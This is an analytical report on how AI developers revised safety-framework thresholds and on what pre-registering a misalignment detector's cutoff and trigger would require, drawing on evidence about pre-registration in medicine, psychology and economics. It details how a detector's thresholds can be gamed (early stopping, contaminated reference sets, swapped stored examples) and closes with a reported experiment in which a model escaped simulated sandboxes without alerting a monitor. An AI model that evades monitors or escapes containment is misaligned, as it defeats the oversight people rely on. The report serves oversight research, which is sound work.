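Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. This was its first model released under ASL-3 protections, which are stricter safeguards against misuse and model theft. Before version 2.2, the ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be able to stop all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

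Anthropic argued that protection against these people was unnecessary at this level. It was worried that large numbers of users might get a model without safeguards, and it considered this more likely to happen through users tricking the model than through a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. It called the change a minor revision to a footnote.

The change kept the capability threshold the same but reduced what Anthropic had to do after a model crossed it. This can help a company under pressure as much as moving the threshold would. In the invented example, the developer could keep both the cutoff of 2.326 and the trigger of 130 but promise to do little more than write a memo if the alarm sounds.

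OpenAI had changed its framework a month earlier, on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3 and o4-mini. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

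These conditions are better than silence, and public acknowledgement would show outsiders that a threshold had changed. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable and whether the extra risk was meaningful.

The timing is less suspicious than it looks. If a company releases a major model every two months, a policy change on a randomly chosen day has about a 13% chance of falling in the eight days before a release. Companies also have an innocent reason to revise a policy just before they first have to apply it, because that is when the staff read it closely and find the mistakes. The dates alone are not enough to tell whether a company was fixing such mistakes or rewrote the standard because it saw that its security would fail. Telling the two apart would require a record of what the company knew when it drafted the change.

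### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has repeatedly reworded its threshold for AI systems that can do AI research. Such systems could speed up progress so much that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready for them.

| Date | How Anthropic worded the threshold | What happened around that time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development | Anthropic introduces the threshold |
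| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating progress | Anthropic adds detail on the safeguards for each level |
| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic said the entry-level threshold was getting hard to rule out |
| April 2026 | The doubling refers to AI capabilities as a whole, and not to researchers' productivity | Readers had pointed out the ambiguity |
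| July 2026 | The overall pace must double, so AI that merely offsets a slowdown does not count | One week before the date at which the August Risk Report assessed the models |

The February 2026 change is the most relevant to misalignment. Under the old policy, once a model could automate entry-level research, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

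In addition to relying on those assessments, Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk the same day. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable. So the company was already doing much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February. The current policy has no threshold for entry-level work. A model now crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. Both conditions require much more than automating a junior researcher's work.

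The duty to argue against sabotage has moved to its own row in the table. It applies as soon as sabotage is plausible, which is a lower bar than automating entry-level research. But it is now a recommendation to the industry, whereas the old policy bound Anthropic itself.

Anthropic gives a general reason for separating recommendations from commitments. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen. It still promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Both promises depend on Anthropic's own assessment of its competitors, and it expects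 that it will often lack the information to make one.

The two later rewordings change which models would count, though they look like technical clarifications. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline in which computing power grows threefold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined ninefold increase. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, giving an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

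Now suppose that progress without AI tools had slowed to threefold a year, and that the tools brought it back up to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the pace, because ninefold progress is two threefold gains in one year. This would not cross the threshold under the July wording, since the overall pace is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that in such a case there could be good reason to expect the trend to continue instead of accelerating, and that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. The argument is reasonable on its own terms, but the April and July clarifications each ruled out the reading that a model would have met sooner.

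Two clarifications are too few to prove a pattern, and Anthropic published both with an explanation. It also used some of its 2026 updates to strengthen oversight. In April, for example, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. But the company chose between readings of its own rule when it had a good idea of what its models could do.

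In May 2026 Anthropic also revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, to match the threat it had in mind more closely. Mowshowitz reads the new wording as narrower, because it covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts and leaves out other ways it might help. He expects AI companies in general to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore the result, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

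The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly grades AI companies on safety, was harsher in July 2026, when it accused companies of "moving the goalposts". The institute is not neutral, because it also campaigns on these questions. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a statement the institute published in November condemning Anthropic's work towards AI that can build itself. The accusation still fits the February rewrite quite well, because Anthropic removed a threshold soon after saying it was struggling to show that its models were below it. It fits the May 2025 change less well, because Anthropic kept the threshold as it was and then applied the stricter safeguards.

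### Cases where a threshold held

Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The security standard was slightly weaker than it had been nine days earlier, but the company still took on real work and expense.

In April 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High under its Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI needed sufficient safeguards before releasing the model. This is an example of a company applying its own scale to its own product and accepting an unwelcome result. The rating probably added little burden by then, because OpenAI had been treating some models as High since July 2025 and had already built safeguards for them.

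OpenAI faced a harder case in August 2026, when it had evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Under the April 2025 framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. This rating is much more burdensome than High because OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, and holding back the release is not enough. A company that wanted to avoid these requirements could have insisted on proof, but OpenAI responded to the evidence while it was still uncertain whether Astra was Critical.

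The most recent example is Anthropic's research threshold, which covers greatly accelerated AI development. Techkoll, citing the research administration organisation CASRAI, reports that by 10 November 2026 Anthropic had changed the prospectus for its stock market listing to say that it "has met" the threshold, rather than that it "may imminently meet" it. Citing the *Financial Times*, Techkoll adds that Anthropic announced on the eve of the listing that it had activated part of its policy.

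After all the rewording, the company did declare the threshold crossed, and at a delicate moment, but there are two reasons not to read too much into this. First, a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, which is a stronger incentive to be frank than any voluntary policy provides. Second, the admission may not have hurt the company. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, claims that Anthropic was privately telling potential investors that self-improving AI was its competitive advantage. If he is right, crossing this threshold was partly good news for the company, whereas a high rate of deception would not be.

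The date of the crossing is also somewhat uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August assessment with access to a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed what Anthropic regards as an early-warning threshold. If so, the company acknowledged the crossing up to four months late.

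METR does not accuse Anthropic of moving the threshold to gain that time, and "plausible" does not mean "proved". But the disagreement shows how much room for interpretation a threshold defined in words leaves. Two groups of experts looked at much of the same evidence and agreed about the danger, yet disagreed about whether the models had crossed the threshold. With a registered cutoff and trigger, they could have disagreed about whether the numbers were well chosen, but hardly about whether the count was above 130.

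### Has anyone loosened a misalignment cutoff after scoring?

There seems to be no documented case of a developer loosening a numerical misalignment cutoff after seeing scores that would have crossed it. Anthropic's changelog, the most detailed of its kind, contains no such case. The closest is the company's 2024 admission that it had replaced the named autonomy tasks with others, but those tasks measured a capability rather than misalignment.

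This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because a policy's changelog can record only changes to the policy, and Anthropic's policy contains no detector cutoff or trigger. An engineer could raise a monitor's cutoff from 2.326 to 2.5, as in the invented example, without changing the policy.

A new cutoff is somewhat more likely to be disclosed in the Risk Reports. Anthropic promises to describe "noteworthy" changes in its safeguards since the previous report, which might include a new cutoff. But Anthropic decides what is noteworthy, and it could easily regard a change that removed 38 false flags and three true ones as routine maintenance. Most such changes would be routine, because engineers who run a monitor every day have to adjust it as the models and the traffic change.

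Employees are better placed to notice. Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 of them, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. But there is no rule about where the cutoff should be, so no choice of cutoff would be a breach they could report.

Outside reviewers face the same obstacle, even when the company cooperates. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, and made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the finished report can judge whether its argument is sound, but they can't learn from it which cutoffs the engineers tried first.

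The public record is therefore much more complete for capability thresholds than for misalignment detectors. Outsiders can track changes to the wording of Anthropic's capability thresholds almost to the day, and Anthropic lists marked-up comparisons for most of the recent versions, though not for the February 2026 rewrite. This record allowed critics to notice the changes and argue about them. No one outside the companies knows whether they originally set numerical thresholds for their misalignment detectors, or what those thresholds were.

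## Has pre-registration worked in other fields?

AI developers have not published thresholds for their misalignment detectors, so the evidence on pre-registration has to come from other fields. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have registered thousands of studies, and others have checked whether the results changed. Favorable findings became much rarer after registration in some settings but stayed about as common in others, where researchers often departed from their plans without saying so.

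### Large heart trials

Medical researchers register a trial in a public database that records the date. The entry names the primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the treatment worked, and any secondary outcomes. Naming the primary outcome in advance, like fixing a cutoff in advance, is meant to stop researchers from choosing it after they see the results. A researcher who takes ten independent measurements has about a 22% chance of finding a significant benefit in at least one, even if the drug does nothing.

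Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

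Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48 to 56%) could have claimed success. That is close to the old rate, and it is the best reason to think that registration caused at least part of the fall.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that the later trials more often compared drugs with effective alternatives, a harder test than a placebo, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration was the cause.

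Their list of trials shows a further weakness. They counted a trial as registered if it registered before publication, and 12 of the 25 later trials were first funded before the 1997 law that created the registry. Those trials may still have registered before anyone saw the results, because large trials usually hide them until the end. But their researchers had years to change their minds about the primary outcome.

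### Companies that test their own drugs

A developer testing its own model is in much the same position as a drug company testing its own drug. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, measured the effect of funding by looking at trials that compared the same psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, which sold the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials that others funded.

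The drugs outperformed their comparisons by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, and sponsorship by a drug's maker added 0.17. Differences in trial design that Oostrom could observe, such as dose and length, explained almost none of the sponsorship effect. Most of it arose because companies were more likely to publish trials that favoured their drug.

In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing trials that had not registered before enrolling patients. The sponsor's advantage was 0.22 standard deviations before the change and about 0.07 afterwards. It was close to zero among registered trials, although the evidence for that difference is weaker. This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone hoping that registration would restrain AI developers, because it concerns people with a large financial interest in the outcome. But it is a before-and-after comparison, and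 Oostrom cannot fully separate the effect of the journals' policy from that of a 2007 US law that required many trials to report their results.

Registration let Oostrom count the trials missing from her data, but it did not make the companies publish everything. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, her data contained results for only 23%.

Regulators' files allow a stricter check because they also contain the results. The University of Oxford's *New review shows improved transparency in antidepressant drug trials* describes a comparison of published papers with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the FDA's records, 15 of 30 trials of four newer antidepressants were negative. Seven of those 15 (47%) were published as negative, compared with 11% of the negative trials of older antidepressants. Reporting had improved considerably, but the other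 eight trials, more than half, were still either missing from the literature or looked positive in print.

### Outcomes that changed between registration and publication

Outcome switching means registering one primary outcome and reporting another. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) looked for it in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each of the 67 papers with the trial's original protocol or registry entry. If a paper declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported, because plans often change for good reasons.

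Even by this lenient standard, 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction. The papers correctly reported 76% of the registered primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers did not identify as new, or more than five per trial.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter, and *The Lancet* published most of its letters after an average delay of 150 days. All five journals had endorsed the reporting guidelines that the trials had broken. Some editors defended switching outcomes. Those at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, for instance, suggested that it was acceptable if it left the main results unaffected.

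The project shows how often researchers depart from a registered plan, but not why, and many of the departures may have been careless. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that offers some evidence about motive. Eight of the studies it covered had checked how switching affected the results, and in half of the trials the switching favoured significant results. The project also does not show that registration failed. Detecting a silent change requires an earlier document to compare with the paper, so nobody can measure how far unregistered trials depart from their plans.

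### Psychology: reviewed plans and unreviewed ones

Psychologists use two kinds of registration. In the ordinary kind, researchers post a plan online and then carry out the study. In a registered report, a journal sends the plan to reviewers before the study begins and promises to publish the results whatever they are.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

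The gap is so large that registered reports almost certainly made some difference, but it does not isolate the effect of fixing a plan in advance. Journals also promise to publish registered reports whatever the result, which removes the reward for a positive result and keeps journals from rejecting negative ones. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, left out registered reports in order to study ordinary registration. They matched 193 registered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics from the same years. The share of positive results was 69% in the registered studies and 68% in the others. The registered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and their researchers more often calculated in advance how many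 participants they needed.

This comparison is fairer than one with a random sample of papers, but the researchers still chose whether to register. Those who did may have been more careful to begin with, which should have made registration look more effective than it is, yet the share of positive results was the same. The counting method may have hidden a difference. Van den Akker and colleagues counted many results in each unregistered paper, while Scheel and colleagues counted only the first hypothesis, usually the one researchers care about most.

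In one field, research linking brain measurements to psychological traits, registered studies were less likely to report a significant association. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviews 515 such studies, of which only 26 mentioned a registration. Of those 26, 81% reported at least one significant association, compared with 97% of the rest. This is weak evidence that registration caused the difference, because so few studies were registered and researchers chose whether to register.

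One explanation for the disappointing results is that psychologists often do not follow their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined the first papers to earn a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Researchers earned the badge by declaring that they had posted a plan, but nobody at the journal reviewed it. Of 38 plans, 11 were too vague or too hard to identify for a comparison. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans exactly, one disclosed every departure, and 24 had at least one departure that the paper did not fully disclose.

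Some departures were trivial. One team disclosed that it had recruited 81 children instead of 80. But 12 of the 27 studies had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding data, and 13 had undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis. These kinds of choices matter most for a detector. The engineer in the invented example, for instance, left out one kind of task.

Practice does not seem to have improved much since then, when badges were new. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) checked 300 studies and again found plans without enough detail and frequent undisclosed departures, with no clear trend over time. But researchers who filled in a more comprehensive template tended to write plans that someone else could carry out.

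### Economics: registration with and without a plan

In economics, registering a study and committing to an analysis are separate steps. The American Economic Association's registry requires only basic information. Researchers can choose whether to attach a pre-analysis plan, which states their hypotheses and how they will test them. The registry does not vet these plans.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, used this separation to compare pre-registration with pre-analysis plans. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Of these articles, 83 reported on trials that were registered before they ended, and 44 of the 83 had a pre-analysis plan.

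Brodeur and colleagues looked in reported statistics for indirect evidence that researchers had adjusted their analyses until they produced significant results. A result counts as significant at the 5% level when its z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is above 1.96. If researchers report honestly and journals do not favour significant results, there should be roughly as many results just above 1.96 as just below. A surplus just above 1.96 suggests selection, but does not show whether researchers or journals were responsible.

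Registration alone made no detectable difference. Among registered trials, however, the share of results just above the line was about 10 percentage points lower for trials with a plan than for those without. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than an insignificant one. The ratio was 1.38 for trials with a plan, 2.09 for registered trials without one and 1.67 for unregistered trials. The gap between 2.09 and 1.67 may be due to chance, but it is possible that some researchers register the bare minimum to make their work look more credible.

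The finding about plans is less secure than the finding about registration. Brodeur and colleagues had not included the analysis in their own registered plan, and the finding did not hold at the 10% significance threshold. Trials with a plan also had no clear advantage over unregistered trials in the share of results just above the 5% threshold. The researchers warn that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory, because some people would then write them only to satisfy the rule.

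They also found that many of the registrations were vague. A researcher who registers "health outcomes" instead of a specific measure, such as the rate of cardiac arrest, can report nearly anything. About a third of the results in the registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration had not mentioned.

### What the successes have in common

No study has varied the features of registration one at a time, so any list of conditions for success is partly a matter of judgement. But the pattern across the three fields is fairly consistent, and the first condition it suggests is that plans be specific. In economics, registration without a detailed plan had no measurable effect, but detailed plans may have helped. For the invented detector, a promise to "investigate elevated rates of deception" would be as vague as "health outcomes", because it would leave both the cutoff and the trigger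 open. A promise to use a cutoff of 2.326 and a trigger of 130 would fix both.

A specific plan achieves little unless someone compares it with the published paper. Reviewers do this for registered reports, and the FDA's files made it possible for antidepressant trials. Nobody did it for the early psychology studies with preregistration badges, and most of them departed from their plans without saying so. The comparison is tedious because researchers change their terminology between plan and paper. Goldacre and colleagues spent between one and seven hours on each trial.

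Finally, undisclosed changes must be penalized. Under the 2005 rule, researchers risked being unable to publish in the journals they most wanted, and the sponsor's advantage shrank. But the journals enforced the timing of registration much more firmly than its content, and outcome switching remained common ten years later. Enforcement of the 2007 law was even weaker. According to Oostrom, fewer than half of trials complied with its reporting requirements, and as of 2020 the US government had never imposed a fine.

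Evidence from medicine also suggests that even mandatory registration may have limited effect. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, who compared results in medical journals before and after registration became compulsory and found no change in the pattern of results around the significance threshold.

### Would it work for AI developers?

The evidence does not apply directly to AI developers, because most of it concerns researchers who, unlike developers, want positive results. A drop in positive results suggests that registration is working among those researchers, whereas if it worked among developers, alarms should become more common. The closest medical equivalent to an alarm is a trial that finds harm, and there is little evidence about such trials. Among Kaplan and Irvin's heart trials, one in each period found significant harm on the primary outcome.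 The antidepressant records are more useful because they show companies becoming more willing to publish failures, although a regulator already had the results.

A developer controls much more of the process than a drug company does. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, according to a figure Oostrom cites, and the patients and hospitals involved know it is happening. A developer can score 10,000 stored transcripts privately and cheaply. It could look at the scores, choose a convenient threshold, and register it the next day. The registration date would be genuine but wouldn't prove anything about what the developer had already seen. Even researchers with no product to sell have this problem. Brodeur and colleagues posted their own plan after collecting their data, and they concede that they cannot prove they posted it before analysing the data.

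The developer also decides what to publish. Goldacre and colleagues could find switched outcomes because the papers they checked reported outcomes. If a developer writes only that monitoring "found no cause for concern" in its safety report, an outsider has no cutoff or count to compare with the registered ones. A developer also does not need a journal's approval to release a model, so it can break its plan without losing anything comparable to a publication. Unless a regulator or a contract adds a penalty, the main consequence is embarrassment if someone notices.

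In some respects, though, the task would be easier than in medicine. A large developer releases a handful of major models a year, so a few people could check every registration. They would also be comparing numbers, and seeing that 2.5 is higher than 2.326 doesn't take the judgement needed to decide whether "racial bias" in a paper means the same as "racial prejudice" in a plan.

Registration could also expose unreported tests, as it did for antidepressants. Suppose the developer in the invented example tests five batches and reports only one, which raised no alarm. If it had to register each batch before running it, readers would see five entries and one result, and could ask what the other four tests found. This works only if the developer cannot run unregistered tests, which is hard to guarantee when it owns the computers.

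A developer that registered its thresholds alone, with nobody checking and nothing at stake, would therefore be closer to the psychologists with badges than to the drug companies after 2005. It might still benefit, since writing a specific plan forces people to settle questions they would otherwise leave open, and the registered psychology studies did have larger samples. But the developers most willing to register would probably already be the most careful. If their models set off more alarms than their competitors' did, it would be hard to tell whether registration had made these developers more honest or they had been more honest from the start.

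## What has to be fixed before the scores are seen?

Registration achieved little in psychology and economics when researchers left their plans vague, so a developer's registration has to fix every choice that could affect whether the alarm sounds. For a misalignment detector, there are nine such choices: the detector's version, the transcripts it will score, the method for combining token scores into a transcript score, the cutoff, the trigger, the number of transcripts, when scoring stops, the response to an alarm, and who may see scores before the decision.

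### What each item prevents

A developer that doesn't fix the detector's version in advance can build several detectors and keep the one that raises the fewest alarms. This takes little effort, because rewriting two sentences can produce a substantially different detector. When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in different ways, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC.

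The registered version of a detector has to include any stored examples it uses for comparison. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. One detector, MTK, scores a prompt by comparing it with 1,600 stored examples. Replacing 200 of these with examples resembling one type of attack raised the detection rate for that attack on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%. On another model, Mistral, the same replacement cut the average detection rate for the other eleven types from 47% to about 10%. The random seeds should be registered too, because the ones that came with MTK ranked first or second out of about 50 on all four models. Tehabsim and colleagues do not suggest why, and registering the seeds beforehand would have removed the need to guess.

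Fixing the transcripts and the rules for excluding any stops the developer from diluting the batch with routine tasks or dropping the kind of task that produced the most flags. The developer also has to fix the rule for combining token scores, because a new rule that lowered every score equally could silence the alarm. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of which tokens to average explained only 0.6% of the variation among their probes, but they measured AUROC, which doesn't change when every score falls by the same amount.

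The developer has to register the cutoff and the trigger together, and the trigger also depends on the sample size. Suppose the developer in the invented example plans to score 10,000 transcripts but looks at the count after the first 1,000. For 1,000 transcripts, the three-deviation rule gives a trigger of 19. A model with 5 deceptive transcripts in 1,000 produces about 14 flags and has about a 5% chance of exceeding that trigger, compared with 75% if all 10,000 are scored. The developer could therefore make an alarm much less likely by stopping early, without changing the registered cutoff or the rule for the trigger. To prevent this, it has to register the number of transcripts and a promise not to stop early.

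A precise alarm is of little use if the developer has promised only "a review" in response. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, lists what a developer must do before internally using a model capable of sabotaging critical work inside an AI company. The requirements include automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning, limited permissions and human oversight of high-stakes decisions. They apply when a model has that capability, but a developer could attach the same kind of list to a count of flags.

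Finally, the developer has to name the people who may see scores early and keep them out of decisions about the threshold. An engineer who has seen the scores can influence those decisions with a casual remark, and a later inspection of the files would not reveal it.

### The order of work

The developer first trains the detector, then sets the threshold on a reference set of harmless transcripts that were not used in training. A detector usually performs better on its training examples than on new ones, so a threshold set on the training examples would be unreliable. The developer then freezes and registers both the detector and the threshold, and only afterwards scores the model under test.

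Engineers can use an older model's transcripts to check beforehand that the software works. If they use the new model's transcripts, they learn roughly what the count will be, and they can use a bug as an excuse to change something and rerun the test, which gives the model another chance to pass. The registration should therefore allow only one run and require the developer to report every run it starts, including those that crash.

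Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, published all 137 entries in their registry, including failed predictions, so readers can see how many attempts lay behind the successes. But they kept the registry in their own repository, and if a developer did the same, its critics would want better proof of the dates.

Running a detector continuously causes the opposite problem, too many false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that testing a stable model daily at p < 0.05 will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year. The invented alarm is much stricter, but if it ran on 10,000 new transcripts every day, a harmless model would still have about a 45% chance of setting it off at least once a year. After a few false alarms, the developer would have a legitimate reason to make the alarm less sensitive. The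 paper proposes a test that limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however often it runs. A developer that monitors continuously should register a test of this kind or a fixed schedule of tests.

### A fixed number or a fixed rule

The developer can register the cutoff as a number, such as 2.326, or as a rule, such as "the score that 1% of reference transcripts exceed". The two are equivalent until the model changes. If a new model's harmless transcripts all score 0.3 higher, the old number flags about 214 in 10,000, and a completely harmless model is almost certain to set off the alarm. If all transcripts score 0.3 lower, a model with 50 deceptive transcripts produces only about 75 flags and is almost certain to pass.

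Real shifts can be larger. Shire and Kim trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each cutoff at a 1% false positive rate, and then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The large fall followed an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the detection rate also dropped from 74% to 37%. AUROC hardly moved in any of the 18, so a developer that checked only AUROC would have missed these shifts. Eight of the ten rises came from a group in which most of the updates trained a raw model to follow instructions, which is a bigger change than a routine update.

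A rule adapts to such shifts, but its usefulness depends on where the reference transcripts come from. The new model itself is the easiest source and the worst. If the cutoff is the score that 1% of the new model's own transcripts exceed, the detector flags 100 in 10,000 whatever the model does. If 200 of those 10,000 were deceptive, including them in the baseline would raise the cutoff to about 3.1, where the detector misses more than half of them, and it would still flag 100 transcripts.

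A trusted reference set avoids this. It consists of transcripts written by people or earlier models and checked by reviewers before the new model existed. The new model reads these transcripts while the detector scores its activations. Because the new model wrote none of the text, it cannot add its own misconduct to the baseline, and its developers learn nothing about its conduct. They can therefore register the rule, find the cutoff, add it to the registration, and only then score the test transcripts. When Shire and Kim reset their cutoffs on stored harmless prompts, the false positive rate returned to within 4% of its target on average.

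Trusted transcripts have to be protected from tampering, though. Shire and Kim also replaced 1% of a 1,000-prompt reference set with high-scoring harmful prompts, after which the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. With 1,000 prompts, a 1% cutoff sits at about the tenth-highest score, so ten planted prompts can fill the top ten places and raise the cutoff.

Contamination can also happen by accident. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found that it usually makes a detector too cautious, so it raises fewer false alarms but misses more. Deleting all the highest-scoring items overcorrects. In the invented example, removing the top 1% of a clean reference set and resetting the cutoff on the rest would double the false positive rate to about 2%. Bashari and colleagues instead have people check the highest-scoring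 items, perhaps 50 of them, and remove only those that don't belong. This works as long as the reviewers can recognise deception when they read it.

A more basic limitation of a trusted set is that it contains none of the new model's own writing. The new model's harmless transcripts may score higher because it writes in a new style or does new kinds of work. Old transcripts will not reveal that, because a detector that reads only text would give them exactly the same scores as before. The developer would then see higher scores on the new model's transcripts and unchanged scores on the trusted set. Widespread mild misconduct would produce the same pattern, so someone has to read the transcripts to find out which caused it.

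### Guaranteeing a false positive rate from a finite sample

Even with a perfectly clean reference set, the score that 1% of it exceeds is only an estimate of the cutoff that gives a 1% false positive rate. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated the usual method of choosing the lowest cutoff that keeps the sample's false positive rate within the limit. The true rate exceeded the limit in about half of 1,000 simulated datasets.

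They recommend Neyman–Pearson classification, which puts a firm limit on one error rate and then makes the other as low as possible. The developer sorts the *n* harmless reference scores from lowest to highest and uses the *k*-th as the cutoff. If α is the highest acceptable false positive rate, then

P(true false positive rate > α) ≤ Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The reasoning is that the cutoff can be too low only if at least *k* of the *n* scores fall below the ideal cutoff, and each does so with probability 1 − α. The developer picks the smallest *k* that keeps the sum below a chosen risk δ.

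With α at 1% and δ at 5%, this needs at least 299 reference transcripts. A small reference set forces the cutoff up and costs the invented detector a good part of its detection rate:

| Reference transcripts | Cutoff | Typical value | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | highest score | 2.83 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 2.60 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 2.39 | 73% |
| 100,000 | about 950th highest | 2.35 | 74% |

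Conformal calibration, a related method, gives each new transcript a p-value of (1 + the number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1), where n is the number of reference scores, and flags the transcript if this is 0.01 or less. A harmless transcript then has at most a 1% chance of being flagged. However, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this limit holds on average over all the reference sets one might have drawn. A developer has only one, and if it happens to contain too few high scores, every later test that uses it will flag too many harmless transcripts.

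Error in the estimated cutoff matters for the trigger because all 10,000 decisions about whether to flag a transcript depend on it. Suppose the invented developer sets the cutoff at the score that 1% of 10,000 reference transcripts exceed. For a harmless model, the estimation error raises the standard deviation of the number of flags from about 10 to about 14, and the chance of a false alarm from under 0.2% to about 2%. With 100,000 reference transcripts, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.2–0.3%.

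Both methods assume that the reference transcripts and the new model's harmless transcripts are independent draws from the same distribution. This is a strong assumption, because conversations from one user or variants of one task resemble each other, and a new model may write differently from an old one. The guarantee also covers only false positives, so a detector that flagged 1% of transcripts at random would satisfy it.

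Detection therefore needs its own check, and recent evidence makes this more pressing. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. One experiment told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. (The figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which it refused.)

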